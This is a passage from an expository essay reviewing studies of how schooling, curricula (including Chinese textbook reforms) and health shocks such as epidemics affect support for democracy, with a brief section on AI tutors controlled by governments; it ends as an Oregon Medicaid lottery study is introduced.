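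Interviewers asked people whether they agreed with seven statements about government, including that "democracy is preferable to any other kind of government" and that the country should choose its leaders through regular, open and honest elections. Agreement with none of the seven changed significantly. Overall agreement rose by 0.023 SD with a standard error of 0.098, a range of −0.17 to 0.22 SD. Because the scholarship produced little extra learning, that range widens to about −0.8 to 1.0 when scaled up to a full SD of learning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a much larger improvement in education would do.

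Attitudes to authority changed much more. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement that men may beat wives and children who misbehave fell by 0.068, from an average of 0.25. The share of the young women in arranged marriages fell from 4.2% to about 1.8%, though this result is less certain. The young women knew more about politics and were more likely to say that citizens should question their leaders rather than show more respect for authority. They were also less satisfied with Kenya's government, economy and democracy. On the same scale, satisfaction with democracy fell by 0.048, from an average of 0.74.

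None of this made them more interested in public affairs or more likely to say they would vote. There is some evidence that it made them more accepting of political violence. The share who agreed that violence is sometimes necessary in a just cause rose by 5.9 percentage points, from 23%, though a version of the measure that accounts for how strongly they agreed shows no significant change. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the young women expected more from politics but were no more confident of getting it by democratic means. The interviews ended in early 2007, months before a disputed presidential election set off ethnic violence across the country.

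In Busia, young women came to want more say over their own lives, but their support for democracy did not measurably rise. This bears on Amodei's expectation that people who want more self-expression will also want democracy. Amodei might answer that four or five years is too short, or that Kenyan democracy at the time offered the women little. Both replies are reasonable, but the second implies that whether people who want autonomy also want democracy depends on what their democracy offers them.

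The experiment also shows that a raw correlation can understate the effect of education as well as exaggerate it. In the comparison schools, girls who scored one SD higher on the tests were 0.18 SD less satisfied with political authority. Based on the experiment, learning enough to score one SD higher lowers satisfaction by an estimated 1.15 SD, more than six times as much. The estimate is imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures.

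Friedman and colleagues think that girls who resent authority tend to leave school early because Kenyan schools rely on corporal punishment, student prefects and rote learning. The girls who stay are therefore more accepting of authority to begin with, which hides much of schooling's effect on them. In a more permissive school system, rebellious teenagers might be more likely to stay, so without an experiment there is no general rule for correcting the raw figure.

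### Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Senegal

National reforms have changed schooling for far more Africans than any scholarship could. Under white minority rule, Zimbabwe kept most black children out of secondary school. The government that took over in 1980 let pupils move automatically from primary to secondary school and built over a thousand secondary schools. The share of primary-school leavers who went on to secondary school rose from 25% in 1979 to 78% in 1986.

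In *Deliberate Disengagement*, Croke, Grossman and colleagues (2015) used Afrobarometer interviews from 1999 to 2012 to compare black Zimbabweans who were 13 or younger in 1980 with those who were 17 or older and had mostly missed the chance to attend secondary school. Full access to secondary school raised education by about two-thirds of a level on a seven-level scale. Each level represents two to four years, so this is between one and three extra years of school, a much larger increase than the European reforms produced.

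Unlike the European and Kenyan studies, this one found that education raised support for democracy. It also made people more interested in politics, more critical of Robert Mugabe's government and more likely to back the opposition, but less likely to take part in politics. Access to secondary school lowered the share who said they had voted by about 8 percentage points, and the shares who had attended a community meeting or contacted a local councillor by about 6 points each. Croke and colleagues argue that people withdrew on purpose. Mugabe's party held regular elections but used violence and fraud to avoid losing them, so voting achieved little and could make the regime look legitimate. The effect on participation faded after the more competitive election of 2008, which led to a period of power-sharing. That supports their explanation, although no survey recorded why individuals took part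 less.

The weak point of this study is that the reform coincided with independence and majority rule, the kind of overlap that Österman and Robinson avoided. People who were 13 in 1980 may have developed different political views from people who were 17, whatever schools they attended. Croke and colleagues found no similar drop in participation when they tested an imaginary reform in 1970. The drop also remained when they looked only at people who could first vote in the 1985 election. Both checks concern participation, so they are less reassuring about the rise in support for democracy.

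In Nigeria, Larreguy and Marshall found that schooling had the opposite effect on participation. They compared places where a 1976 reform expanded education by different amounts, and education made people more likely to vote, contact politicians, attend community meetings and follow political events. Croke and colleagues point out that Nigeria's elections offered a more meaningful contest than Zimbabwe's. But the Nigerian results concern involvement in politics, and people can be involved while supporting almost any form of government.

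Larreguy and Liu (2023), in *When does education increase political participation?*, found that the effect of education can change within a single country. Senegal began a school-building programme in 2001 and had built 666 middle schools by 2011. The programme made the most difference to children in places where few people had previously finished middle school. Larreguy and Liu therefore compared the gap between younger and older people in those places with the same gap in places that already had good access to schooling.

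Over the whole period from 2002 to 2015, better access to education had no clear effect on political participation. It increased support for limits on the president's power, including term limits, but did not clearly increase support for other democratic institutions, as measured by an index that includes preferring democracy and rejecting one-party and military rule.

The results were different in the 2005 and 2008 surveys, when President Abdoulaye Wade was harassing journalists and opponents and extending his own powers. People with better access to education judged Senegal's democracy more harshly and participated more. Their support for democratic institutions and checks on the president, combined in one index, was 12 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure to the programme. Larreguy and Liu conclude that educated people notice threats to democracy sooner and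 respond to them. They found no evidence that unhappiness with government performance explained the result, because education affected views of corruption but not of performance.

This is some of the best evidence that education can increase support for democracy, but it comes from very young adults. The programme could help only people who were 16 or younger in 2002, so they were at most 19 in the 2005 survey and 22 in the 2008 survey. Those near the upper age limit had also received only part of the extra schooling. It would be useful to know how the same people respond to a threat in their thirties or forties.

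### Universities and the graduate gap

In rich democracies, the widest political divide by education is often between graduates and everyone else. British research suggests that most of this divide arises before university. Simon used a household survey covering 1994 to 2020 to compare siblings with and without degrees. Siblings share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so comparing them removes these influences even when no survey has measured them.

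The sibling comparison cut the estimated effect of a degree on cultural attitudes by at least 70%. The remaining effect was small and not always in a liberal direction. Simon told Times Higher Education, "It's not uni that's making us liberal." Simon also said that liberal people choose university more often, but the drop in the estimate shows something slightly different, which is that families whose children become graduates also tend to raise children with liberal views.

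Sibling comparisons don't remove differences in personality between siblings, such as when one sister loves argument and the other hates it. Graduates may also pass their new opinions on to their siblings, which would make the effect of university look too small. Most of the attitudes in this study were measured when people were in their twenties, before a career had much time to change their views.

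Some British evidence is more positive. In a 2022 study that followed people born in 1970 over time, Ralph Scott found that gaining a degree reduced authoritarianism and racial prejudice. In *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?* (2025), Simon, Devine and Furlong followed 6,642 people in England and Wales who obtained degrees between 2014 and 2024. The graduates' attitudes became slightly more liberal and left-wing while they were at university. The shift in social attitudes was larger among students outside the humanities and social sciences, which doesn't fit the theory that left-wing lecturers in those subjects convert their students.

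These studies also did not measure support for democracy itself. Simon's sibling study measured opinions about gender roles, the environment and the economy. In the other two studies, "authoritarian" describes social values such as deference to authority, which a person can hold while preferring elected government to any alternative. The studies show how misleading the raw gap between graduates and non-graduates can be, but the share of the gap that disappears might be different for attitudes to democracy.

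### Whether education gets people to vote

Voting is much easier to measure than support for democracy because officials record who votes, which gives researchers samples large enough to find very small effects. Almén, Elinder and colleagues (2025), in *Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?*, linked voting records from seven elections and referendums to the schooling of about 1.2 million Swedes born between 1943 and 1954. During their childhoods, Sweden was extending compulsory schooling to nine years and adopting a new curriculum meant to produce democratic citizens. Municipalities made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare children of the same age under the old and new systems.

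Swedes with one more year of school voted in about 2.5 percentage points more of these elections. The reform raised voting by only 0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.083. Since it added about 0.28 years of school on average, the largest plausible effect is (0.07 + 1.96 × 0.083) / 0.28, or about 0.8 points for each extra year. This kind of schooling can therefore explain at most about a third of the 2.5-point gap. No study of support for democracy has estimated the effect of schooling nearly this precisely.

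College may have a larger effect. In *Educating for Democracy?*, Jensen (2025) followed 9,387 Americans who finished high school in 2004, just as they became old enough to vote. Jensen compared the change in turnout between the 2004 and 2008 presidential elections for those who went to college in between and those who did not. This removes differences between the groups that affect turnout equally in both elections, as having a politically active family might. In the preferred models, which use more closely matched comparison groups, college raised turnout by 8.9 to 10.6 percentage points.

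The method assumes that both groups' turnout would have changed by the same amount without college. Jensen checked this using people who went to college only after 2008. Between 2004 and 2008, their turnout rose 1.9 points more than that of people who never went, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were as large as 4 points, an effect of at least 4.9 points would remain. A bigger worry is that the survey relied on people to report whether they had voted. If college teaches people that they ought to vote, it may also make them more likely to say they voted when they didn't.

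The American and Swedish results can both be right. College is a larger change than a few extra months of compulsory school. Jensen also measured turnout within four years, while many of the Swedish records come from people in their fifties or older. Young people who skip college may vote less at first and catch up later. Swedish turnout was also around 90% in most of these elections, which left little room for any reform to raise it.

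### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises only because studies measure different outcomes. A Zimbabwean who comes to prefer democracy and therefore stays home on election day would count as evidence for education's civic benefits in a study of attitudes but against them in a study of turnout. A Kenyan who becomes less satisfied with democracy may still support it but expect more from it. In Österman and Robinson's data, longer schooling under democracies made people more interested in politics and more willing to join protests, boycotts and petitions, but did not change their support for democracy in principle.

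This doesn't explain why schooling increased support for democracy in Zimbabwe but not in Europe's former dictatorships. The Zimbabwean reform added more schooling than the European ones, which makes any effect easier to find. Interviewers also surveyed Zimbabweans while Mugabe was still in power, but surveyed Hungarians, Poles, Portuguese and Spaniards years after their dictatorships had ended. People who rejected one-man rule in Zimbabwe, and in Senegal under Wade, were partly judging the man in office. Education may make people quicker to judge a leader this way without making them more attached to democracy. If so, the effect could disappear once the threat had passed, as it seems to have done in Senegal.

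The level of schooling probably matters too, but the existing evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The European reforms mostly affected teenagers who could already read, in countries where nearly everyone went to school. The African expansions opened secondary education to people whose parents had often been shut out of it. The European and African countries also had different governments and economies, and people in the two sets of studies answered different questions. Nobody has yet given similar people in the same country different amounts of primary, secondary and university education and compared their later support for democracy.

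A more basic problem is that the studies are too small. If each year of school raises support in principle by 0.05 SD, and one SD on the European scale is 0.6 points (an assumed figure), a reform that adds 0.6 years would raise average support by 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 points. With a standard error of 0.025, a study would find a statistically significant effect only about one time in nine. To find it four times in five, researchers would need roughly 15 times as many respondents as the 10,764 in the European analysis. Sweden's voting records made a sample that large possible for turnout, but no government has comparable records of its citizens' views on democracy.

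Small samples have misled researchers in this field before. Jensen calculates that three of the earlier studies of college and turnout were too small to reliably detect an effect of less than 24 percentage points. Their estimates were positive but not statistically significant, and other researchers took them as evidence that college makes no difference. When Jensen pooled the earlier results, the average effect was positive and significant. The European and Kenyan estimates for support in principle show no similar sign of a missed effect, since both are very close to zero, but two imprecise estimates could both be that close by chance.

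Even if schooling makes individuals more supportive of democracy, giving everyone more of it might not raise support across the population. Some of the benefit of education comes from having more of it than other people, which helps a person get a better job and more influential friends. If these advantages are why graduates vote more or hold more liberal views, educating everyone would change who has them without giving them to many more people. Jensen cites evidence that education both raises turnout overall and shifts it from one group to another. Comparing people with more and less schooling in the same country doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if they all had more.

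## How much depends on what is taught and who controls it?

Schools in Franco's Spain taught different things from schools in Sweden, and governments have usually cared about what schools teach. Paglayan (2022) points out in *Education or Indoctrination* that most children in Europe and Latin America were already attending primary school before their countries became democracies. The rulers who built those schools were often absolute monarchs or small oligarchies. If schooling reliably turned people against such rulers, they were funding something that would help remove them from power.

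### Why autocrats build schools

Paglayan argues that rulers expected schools to protect them. The early advocates of state schooling thought that children, unlike adults, were still malleable enough to learn obedience. Lessons would teach the poor to be content with what they had. Punishing children who questioned the teacher would show them that defiance would be punished, and daily routines, such as marching in silence from the classroom to the break room, would make obedience a habit. Few poor children went beyond primary school, because secondary schools and universities were for the upper classes. Frederick II of Prussia, who made rural primary schooling compulsory in 1763, wanted village children to learn just enough that they would "not run away from the villages but remain there contentedly".

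Fear of revolt persuaded reluctant elites to pay for primary schools. Using enrolment records from 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, Paglayan estimates that a civil war raised primary enrolment by 11.2 percentage points in the long run, compared with a pre-war rate of 20%. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated new primary schools in the provinces that had rebelled. It might have done this to buy off angry provinces, so Paglayan also compared what Chilean politicians said before and after the war. The war had convinced them that schools must improve the "moral character" of the masses to prevent another war.

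Autocrats have also expanded schooling for other reasons. Communist governments did so partly to help the poor who supported them and partly to supply industry with workers, and some states wanted better soldiers. But these motives don't explain the earliest cases well. England trailed much of Europe in primary education even though it led the Industrial Revolution. Frederick had approved a similar school plan in 1754, after a run of peasant revolts but before the Seven Years War.

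Elected leaders sometimes react to unrest in the same way. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, repeats an example from 2020, when President Trump responded to the Black Lives Matter demonstrations by setting up a commission to promote "patriotic education".

This history is good evidence of what rulers wanted from schools, but weak evidence that schools achieved it. Modernization theory also predicts that mass schooling will come before democracy, so the order of events fits both accounts. Frederick may have been wrong about how learning to read would affect peasants. To find out, researchers need to compare people whose schools taught them different things.

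### Authoritarian lessons in Europe

Lindskog and Carelli (2024), in *Children of the State*, asked whether authoritarian lessons cancel out the effect of schooling on attitudes. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that schools teach the values of the regime they operate under. Lindskog and Carelli instead used a database of education laws and decrees. They counted a curriculum as authoritarian if the law required training in nationalism, the regime's ideology or devotion to a leader, without any democratic content. They counted teachers as ideologically bound if a dictatorship made them meet a requirement such as party membership. The two approaches can give different results. France, for example, was a democracy in the late 1940s, but its rules for teachers and lessons had several authoritarian elements. Laws don't always describe what happens in classrooms, and teachers may teach the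 required ideology without enthusiasm.

Their main outcome is opposition to "autocratic leadership", not support for democracy. People count as opposed if they disagree with both of two statements from the European Social Survey, one saying that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn, and the other that the country most needs loyalty towards its leaders.

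The first analysis covers 49,469 people in 29 European countries and matches each to the school system in force when they were ten. On an index from 2 to 10, opposition to autocratic leadership rose by 0.28 points with each step up a seven-step education scale among people who had not had an authoritarian curriculum, but by only 0.16 points among those who had. The second analysis uses answers from about 107,000 people in 72 countries to questions about strong leaders and having a democratic system, which measure support for democracy much more directly. The link between education and these answers was again about two-fifths weaker among people taught an authoritarian curriculum.

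The evidence about teachers is weaker. Ideological requirements for teachers appeared to weaken the link with education by 0.05 points per step, but without Germany the figure drops to 0.02 and is only borderline significant. The result without Germany is probably more reliable, because the database treats Germany as a single school system even for the decades when it was two countries.

In the same estimates, people with the least education who had an authoritarian curriculum are *more* opposed to autocratic leadership than similar people who didn't, by about 0.5 points. The gap reverses only towards the top of the education scale, where those who had an authoritarian curriculum are about 0.2 points less opposed. At the average level of education the two groups are close, with the authoritarian-taught group slightly more opposed. The paper's subtitle, *Ideological Education Increases Support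 for Autocratic Leadership*, therefore fits only the well educated. One explanation is that living under a dictatorship turns people against it, which Lindskog and Carelli connect to research on repression in China and Ukraine. Long exposure to the regime's schools may then undo some of that reaction.

These findings are correlational, so the researchers turned to a study of 19 school-reform laws in 15 European countries. Six of the laws took effect in authoritarian school systems, in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Portugal and Spain. The reforms added an average of 0.36 years of school. Positive numbers in the table mean more opposition to autocratic leadership, on a scale from 1 to 5.

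| Method | Democratic school systems | Authoritarian school systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, with curved trends across birth years | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Straight-line trends | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| No trends, nearest birth years only | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Curved trends, five birth years on each side | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Imaginary reform five years earlier | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Imaginary reform ten years earlier | 0.01 | 0.22 |

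The results for democratic systems are fairly steady, and they disappear, as they should, when the researchers assign the reform a false, earlier date. For authoritarian systems, the estimated effect changes sign with the method and is larger for a false reform date than for the real one. None of these authoritarian estimates is statistically significant. Lindskog and Carelli say the contrast between the two systems validates their argument, but they don't report a test of it. Judging roughly from the sample sizes and significance levels, the gap of 0.22 in the main estimates has a standard error of between 0.12 and 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. In the reforms they studied, extra schooling probably made people less deferential in democratic systems, but its effect in authoritarian systems remains unknown.

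Even the 0.13 looks too large. In the first analysis, before any adjustment for background, each step on the education scale is associated with a difference of about 0.16 points on this shorter scale. The education scale has only seven steps, from primary school to a university degree, so an estimate of 0.13 would mean that four extra months of school make almost as much difference as a full step. Either the reforms changed more than the length of schooling, or chance has inflated the estimate.

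Österman and Robinson studied many of the same reforms and found no effect on support for democracy in principle. Both results can be right, because a parent who wants less obedient children need not care more about elections. The Kenyan scholarship experiment also found a change in attitudes to authority but not in support for democracy. Differences in method may also explain some of the disagreement. Lindskog and Carelli used interviews from about a decade or more later, a wider range of birth years, and curved trends, which can fit noise near the cut-off. Asking the same people both sets of questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the different questions.

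### Changing the lessons but not the length of school

A reform that lengthens schooling gives pupils more of whatever the school already teaches. Researchers can more easily isolate the effect of what is taught when the content of lessons changes but the time spent on them doesn't.

East Germany came close to providing such a test. Children there started school in the year they turned six if their birthday fell before 1 June, and a year later if it didn't. When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a child born in May had therefore spent one more year in socialist schools than a child born that June. Neundorf (2025), in *Teaching Democracy*, compared such children and used West Germans and other age groups to remove any effect of the birthday itself. The extra year of socialist schooling reduced support for democracy by 5.8 percentage points and satisfaction with it by 4.3 points.

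The May children mostly had one more year of school under the old system and one fewer under the new one. Neundorf points out that the damage could come from the socialist lessons they had or from the democratic lessons they missed. If the second explanation is right, a government could do damage just by leaving politics out of the curriculum.

Neundorf looked beyond Germany by matching the survey answers of 760,000 people in 106 countries to expert ratings of what schools taught when those people were between 5 and 15, and concludes that democratic school content has a lasting influence on attitudes. This evidence is much weaker than the German comparison because countries whose schools teach democratic values tend to be democracies (the correlation is 0.75), and children in democracies also grow up with elections, opposition parties and a freer press, which may also shape their attitudes.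 The analysis adjusts for a country's wealth and corruption during a person's childhood, but it adjusts for the country's level of democracy only at the time of the survey.

China is the best-documented case of a government rewriting what its schools teach. In 2001 the education ministry announced that schools should give pupils "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Between 2004 and 2010 the provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks at different times, and only for entering pupils. Pupils one year ahead in the same school kept the old books until they finished, and took a college entrance exam based on them.

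Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared students who had used the new textbooks with those who had used the old ones, controlling for lasting differences between provinces and nationwide differences between year groups. About 94% picked out the expected textbook from pictures of the covers, so the books had evidently reached the right classrooms.

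The new textbooks use the word "democracy" 282 times, up from 11, and "election" 120 times, up from 2. But they describe a democracy in which citizens vote and take part under the leadership of the Communist Party, and they call participation without that leadership "disorderly". The table shows how the students' attitudes differed.

| Attitude | Effect of the new textbooks (SD) | Standard error |
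|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government, courts, police and army | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribes unnecessary | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Doubts about ordinary people's judgement and about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Trust in people generally and in bodies such as banks and charities | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The last row suggests that the books raised trust in the state in particular and did not just make students more trusting in general. The government didn't achieve everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their concern for the environment, which the books were supposed to increase, fell if anything.

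One question in the survey measures support for democracy directly. Only 31% of the students said that democracy is preferable to any other political system. The rest said that an authoritarian government could sometimes be better or that it made no difference to people like them. The new textbooks raised the share giving one of these other answers by about 7 percentage points, but the standard error was 4 points, so the increase could be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues also gave a paper version of the survey to 347 students who had not answered online. The results for trust in government held up well, but the results for the group of questions that includes the one on democracy were quite different. The textbooks very probably improved students' opinion of their government, but it is much less certain that they also reduced support for democracy.

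Cantoni and colleagues can't fully rule out that the students had only learned which answers were safe, since a textbook that teaches what the state thinks also teaches what it is wise to tell a stranger. But they fairly point out that the answers varied widely and were often critical, with one student in five rating their trust in the central government at the middle of the scale or below. Attitudes also changed by similar amounts among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less. The effect at Peking University could be larger or smaller than elsewhere, because its students were unusually good at absorbing textbooks but the university also has a reputation for liberal and critical opinion.

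In the Chinese case, schooling left students thinking better of Chinese "democracy" and, if anything, worse of democracy with unrestricted elections, although optimists expect these attitudes to move together. A survey that asked the students only how democratic their country is would have recorded progress. People in autocracies tend to overrate how democratic their country is, while people in established democracies underrate it, according to Neundorf's comparison of public opinion with expert ratings.

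### More school under the same government

Evidence from China suggests that more years of school reduce trust, even if the lessons teach it. In *Educating for Growth, Breeding Skepticism*, De Vera, Garcia-Brazales and Lin (2026) studied China's 1986 law that made nine years of school compulsory. Provinces adopted the law at different times, and it applied only to people aged 15 or younger. Each extra year of school raised people's concern about government corruption by 5% of a standard deviation. It also lowered their agreement that the income gap must widen for the economy to prosper, a claim the state had used to justify rising inequality, by 7% of a standard deviation.

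De Vera and colleagues suggest that much of this happened after people left school. Education moved them into higher-status jobs, where they probably ran into barriers that talent and effort could not overcome, and they came to think that talent and effort mattered less for success. They were also less satisfied with the government's performance, but less willing to see the rich pay more tax to help the poor, apparently because they doubted the state would use the money well. None of these outcomes measures support for democracy.

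De Vera and colleagues mainly compared younger and older people in the same province, so part of the effect could be a general change between generations. They repeated the analysis with people born closer to the cut-off and got similar but less precise results.

The two Chinese studies may have reached different results because they surveyed people at different stages of life. The Peking students had left high school at most four years before the survey and had little experience of work or of dealing with officials. The people affected by the 1986 law had been adults for many years. Textbooks may raise trust until working life wears it down. Or the newer textbooks may have been more persuasive than those used in the 1980s and 1990s. Surveying the Peking students again in their forties would help decide between these explanations.

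### A three-minute lesson from outside the school

Governments control schools more easily than they control what people watch on their phones. Neundorf's second project tested whether short online videos could teach adults to value democracy. The researchers recruited people in 33 countries through Facebook and Instagram ads and randomly assigned them to watch one of four animated videos. Three made a case for democracy: one based on civil and social rights, another on institutions such as independent courts, and the third on economic growth and public services. The fourth, for comparison, was about the advantages of exploring space. The main analysis covers about 41,000 people.

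People who saw a democracy video moved about 0.27 points further towards preferring democracy than those who saw the space video, on a scale where the largest possible change was 10. They also rejected authoritarian alternatives more strongly, by roughly 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to one person in ten moving up a step. They knew slightly more about liberal democracy, but their willingness to defend it rose much less.

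Neundorf reports in *Online democracy education can work, new evidence shows*, published by Democracy Without Borders, that the effects appeared in both democracies and autocracies and were strongest among young people and those least engaged in politics. That is encouraging, since ordinary civic education tends to miss these groups. But the autocracies in the study, such as Nicaragua and Venezuela, are places where researchers can recruit through Facebook, and China is not one of them.

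A three-minute video changed answers on a four-point scale by more than the largest plausible effect of half a year of compulsory schooling in Österman and Robinson's study. The comparison favors the video because researchers questioned viewers right after they watched it, but questioned the Europeans in the schooling study years or decades after they left school. The viewers had also stated their preference beforehand, so some may have guessed which way the researchers hoped they would move. Neundorf could still detect the effect after ten days, and in some cases up to two weeks, which makes such guessing a less likely explanation. But an attitude that is supposed to sustain a political system would need to last much longer than two weeks.

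Videos about rights and institutions worked better than the one about democracy's economic benefits, and Democracy Without Borders adds that their effects lasted longer. This gives some reason to doubt that prosperity alone will build support for democracy, although hearing about economic growth is not the same as living through it.

### If the teacher is an AI system

None of these studies tested an AI tutor. They do suggest why the political effect of one would depend heavily on who controls it.

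In the past, a ruler who wanted to shape children's opinions needed both a textbook and someone willing to teach it. Relying on teachers slowed the process. Chinese provinces introduced the new politics textbooks only after training their teachers, which helps explain why the change took six years. Dictatorships have also worked to secure teachers' loyalty. When Italy's fascist government demanded an oath from its 1,225 university professors, only about a dozen refused, according to Lindskog and Carelli. But a teacher who swore the oath could still teach the official lesson badly.

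An AI tutor would combine the roles of textbook and teacher. A ministry that controlled the tutor's instructions could change its answers to every pupil on the same day, without retraining anybody. It could also have the tutor respond to a doubtful pupil's objections one by one, which no textbook can do. Amodei worries that machines, unlike soldiers and officials, would never refuse an autocrat's orders, and this worry applies to teaching as well.

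The same technology could weaken a ministry's control over what pupils learn. A pupil who can ask an AI system built abroad any question may learn things that the official textbook leaves out, much as Nicaraguans could watch Neundorf's videos. That depends on whether the government can filter or rewrite answers about politics, and whether anyone outside the government can inspect those answers. These arrangements differ between contracts, and the nationality of the company that built the model doesn't determine them.

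Many tutors will teach only subjects such as arithmetic and reading. They could influence political attitudes only through the skills they teach and the jobs those skills lead to. De Vera and colleagues' results suggest that, over decades, such skills and jobs can make people more critical of an autocratic government, even when the lessons favour it. The results do not show a rise in support for democracy. A tutor that also taught history and civics could have a faster effect. The East German and Chinese results suggest that a single year of school, or one set of textbooks, can change political attitudes, and in an autocracy the government would usually decide the direction of that change.

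## Do better health and greater well-being raise support for democracy?

Vaccines don't carry political messages as textbooks can, so if better health raises support for democracy, it must do so indirectly, for example by making people less afraid. The best-known account of how this might happen comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who worked on the World Values Survey.

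### From security to self-expression

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel argue that people prioritize what they lack. People who might go hungry or lose a child to measles put survival first and tend to prize order, conformity and strong authority, while those who have never faced such dangers take survival for granted and care more about self-expression, which leads them to want a political system that gives them a say. People form these priorities while growing up and rarely change them much afterwards, so a society's values shift mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones, which takes decades. Amodei's explanation follows much the same steps.

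The evidence that security changes values comes largely from comparing generations. In 1970 Inglehart began asking western Europeans to choose between goals such as keeping order, holding down prices, protecting free speech and giving people more say in government. Those born after the Second World War were more likely to choose free speech and more say in government, and the difference persisted as they aged, so youth alone didn't explain it. Support for these two goals also dipped when inflation rose, as the theory predicts. But postwar Europeans were also better educated and less religious than their parents, and their greater security combined income, peace and health, which improved together. The comparison therefore can't show how much the improvement in health contributed.

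The link from self-expression values to democracy is harder to establish. Across countries, these values are strongly correlated with democratic government. The usual index of them measures whether people prioritize free speech and a say in government over order and stable prices, are happy, trust others, tolerate homosexuality, and have signed a petition or would be willing to. Because the index includes happiness, a high score isn't independent evidence that happiness leads people to value self-expression. People are also more willing to sign petitions where it is safe, so democracy may raise the score rather than result from these values.

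None of the five parts measures whether people prefer democracy to a strong leader. Inglehart explained why in a 2003 article: large majorities praise democracy almost everywhere, including in autocracies, and tolerance, trust and well-being predict how democratic a country is much better than such praise does. He may be right about what predicts democracy, but that is a separate dispute. Because the five parts leave out support for democracy, the evidence for his theory is mostly about a different attitude, and the Kenyan scholarship experiment showed that one can change without the other.

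If the theory extends to support for democracy, the most secure generations should be the most attached to it. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk reported the opposite in 2016. More than two-thirds of Americans born in the 1930s gave the highest score when asked how important it was to them to live in a democracy, compared with about 30% of those born in the 1980s. Critics, including Welzel, replied that counting only the highest score exaggerates the gap and that young people may become more attached to democracy as they age. These are good objections to the claim that support is collapsing, but they don't show the rise in support across generations that the theory would lead us to expect.

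### Disease and deference to authority

According to a rival account, the disease-threat hypothesis, conformity and wariness of strangers once protected people from disease, so people still favour both, along with authoritarian rule, where infection is common. In *Pathogens and Politics* (2013), Damian Murray, Mark Schaller and Peter Suedfeld found that people in countries with more infectious disease scored higher on measures of authoritarian personality and had more authoritarian governments. They also found the link between disease and authoritarian government in a sample of small traditional societies, even after allowing for other dangers such as famine.

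In 2021 Leor Zmigrod and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from more than 240,000 people, both across American regions and across 47 countries. The link appeared for diseases that people catch from one another but not for those they catch only from animals. This fits the hypothesis well, because avoiding strangers doesn't protect against a disease that only animals transmit.

The main objection is that countries are not independent cases. Neighbouring countries share a climate, diseases, religions and often a colonial past, so a cluster of hot, poor and autocratic countries may amount to one piece of evidence counted many times. When Lindell Bromham and colleagues accounted for societies' geographic proximity and cultural relatedness in *Parasites and politics* (2018), the links between parasites and both authoritarianism and democracy became weak or disappeared. Parasites also predicted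 religiosity and collectivism no better than general measures of climate or biodiversity did, which suggests that the apparent effect of parasites reflected something else about hot places. Causation may also run from politics to disease, since a government that answers to few people has less reason to spend on clean water and clinics.

Following one country over time avoids most of these problems. After Covid-19 broke out in Spain, people expressed a stronger preference for strong leadership and for rule by experts, according to research by Francesc Amat and colleagues summarized in *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2021). Supporting democracy includes rejecting these two alternatives, so this is unusually direct evidence that disease can weaken that support. It doesn't show that fear of infection was the reason. People may want experts in charge during an emergency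 simply because they expect experts to handle it better, and may stop wanting them once it is over.

### Epidemics and trust in government

Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy studied how epidemics affect political trust over a lifetime. They combined Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018 with a record of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970. They focused on people who were 18 to 25 when an epidemic struck, the age when political outlooks seem to settle, and compared them with other generations interviewed in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything that changed the whole country's opinion of its government at the time of the interview.

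People with the highest exposure at that age were 5.1 percentage points less likely than people with no exposure to have confidence in their national government. They were also 7.2 points less likely to believe elections were honest and 6.2 points less likely to approve of their country's leader. On average, the effects lasted nearly two decades.

Several checks support a causal reading. Eichengreen and colleagues found no similar effect on people who were older or younger when the epidemic struck, or on immigrants who spent those years in another country. Exposure reduced confidence in the public health system but not in institutions such as the army. The loss of political trust was larger and lasted longer among people who lived through an epidemic under a weak government. People seem to have been judging how well the authorities coped.

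None of these outcomes measures support for democracy. A person who doubts that elections are honest may want honest elections even more. People with high exposure were less likely to have voted in a recent national election, but more likely to have joined a peaceful demonstration or signed a petition. Signing petitions counts towards the index of self-expression values. They also trusted their leaders less, which doesn't fit the deference expected under the disease-threat hypothesis.

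The effect was also specific to infectious disease. Eichengreen and colleagues found no comparable loss of trust after exposure to non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease. If AI helped to prevent pandemics, it might therefore protect political trust, but the study gives no reason to expect the same from a cure for cancer.

A government that handles an epidemic well can even gain trust. Eichengreen and colleagues describe another study, by Flückiger, Ludwig and Önder, which found that in West Africa between 2013 and 2016, trust in the president, parliament and police rose more in the areas that Ebola hit harder, especially where the authorities responded successfully. But an autocracy can also run a competent vaccination campaign, and would presumably earn the same kind of trust.

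Historical research described in *Health: A Political Choice* also linked influenza deaths in Italian cities in 1918 to votes for Mussolini in 1924. Fascist squads attacked and intimidated opponents during that election, so the votes are a poor measure of what people wanted.

### A lottery for health insurance

Epidemics show the effects of worsening health, while a 2008 lottery in Oregon offered a rare test of the effects of better access to health care. The state had room for some more people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, and drew names at random from a waiting list of about 75,000. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein matched the list to the state's voting records in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (2019).

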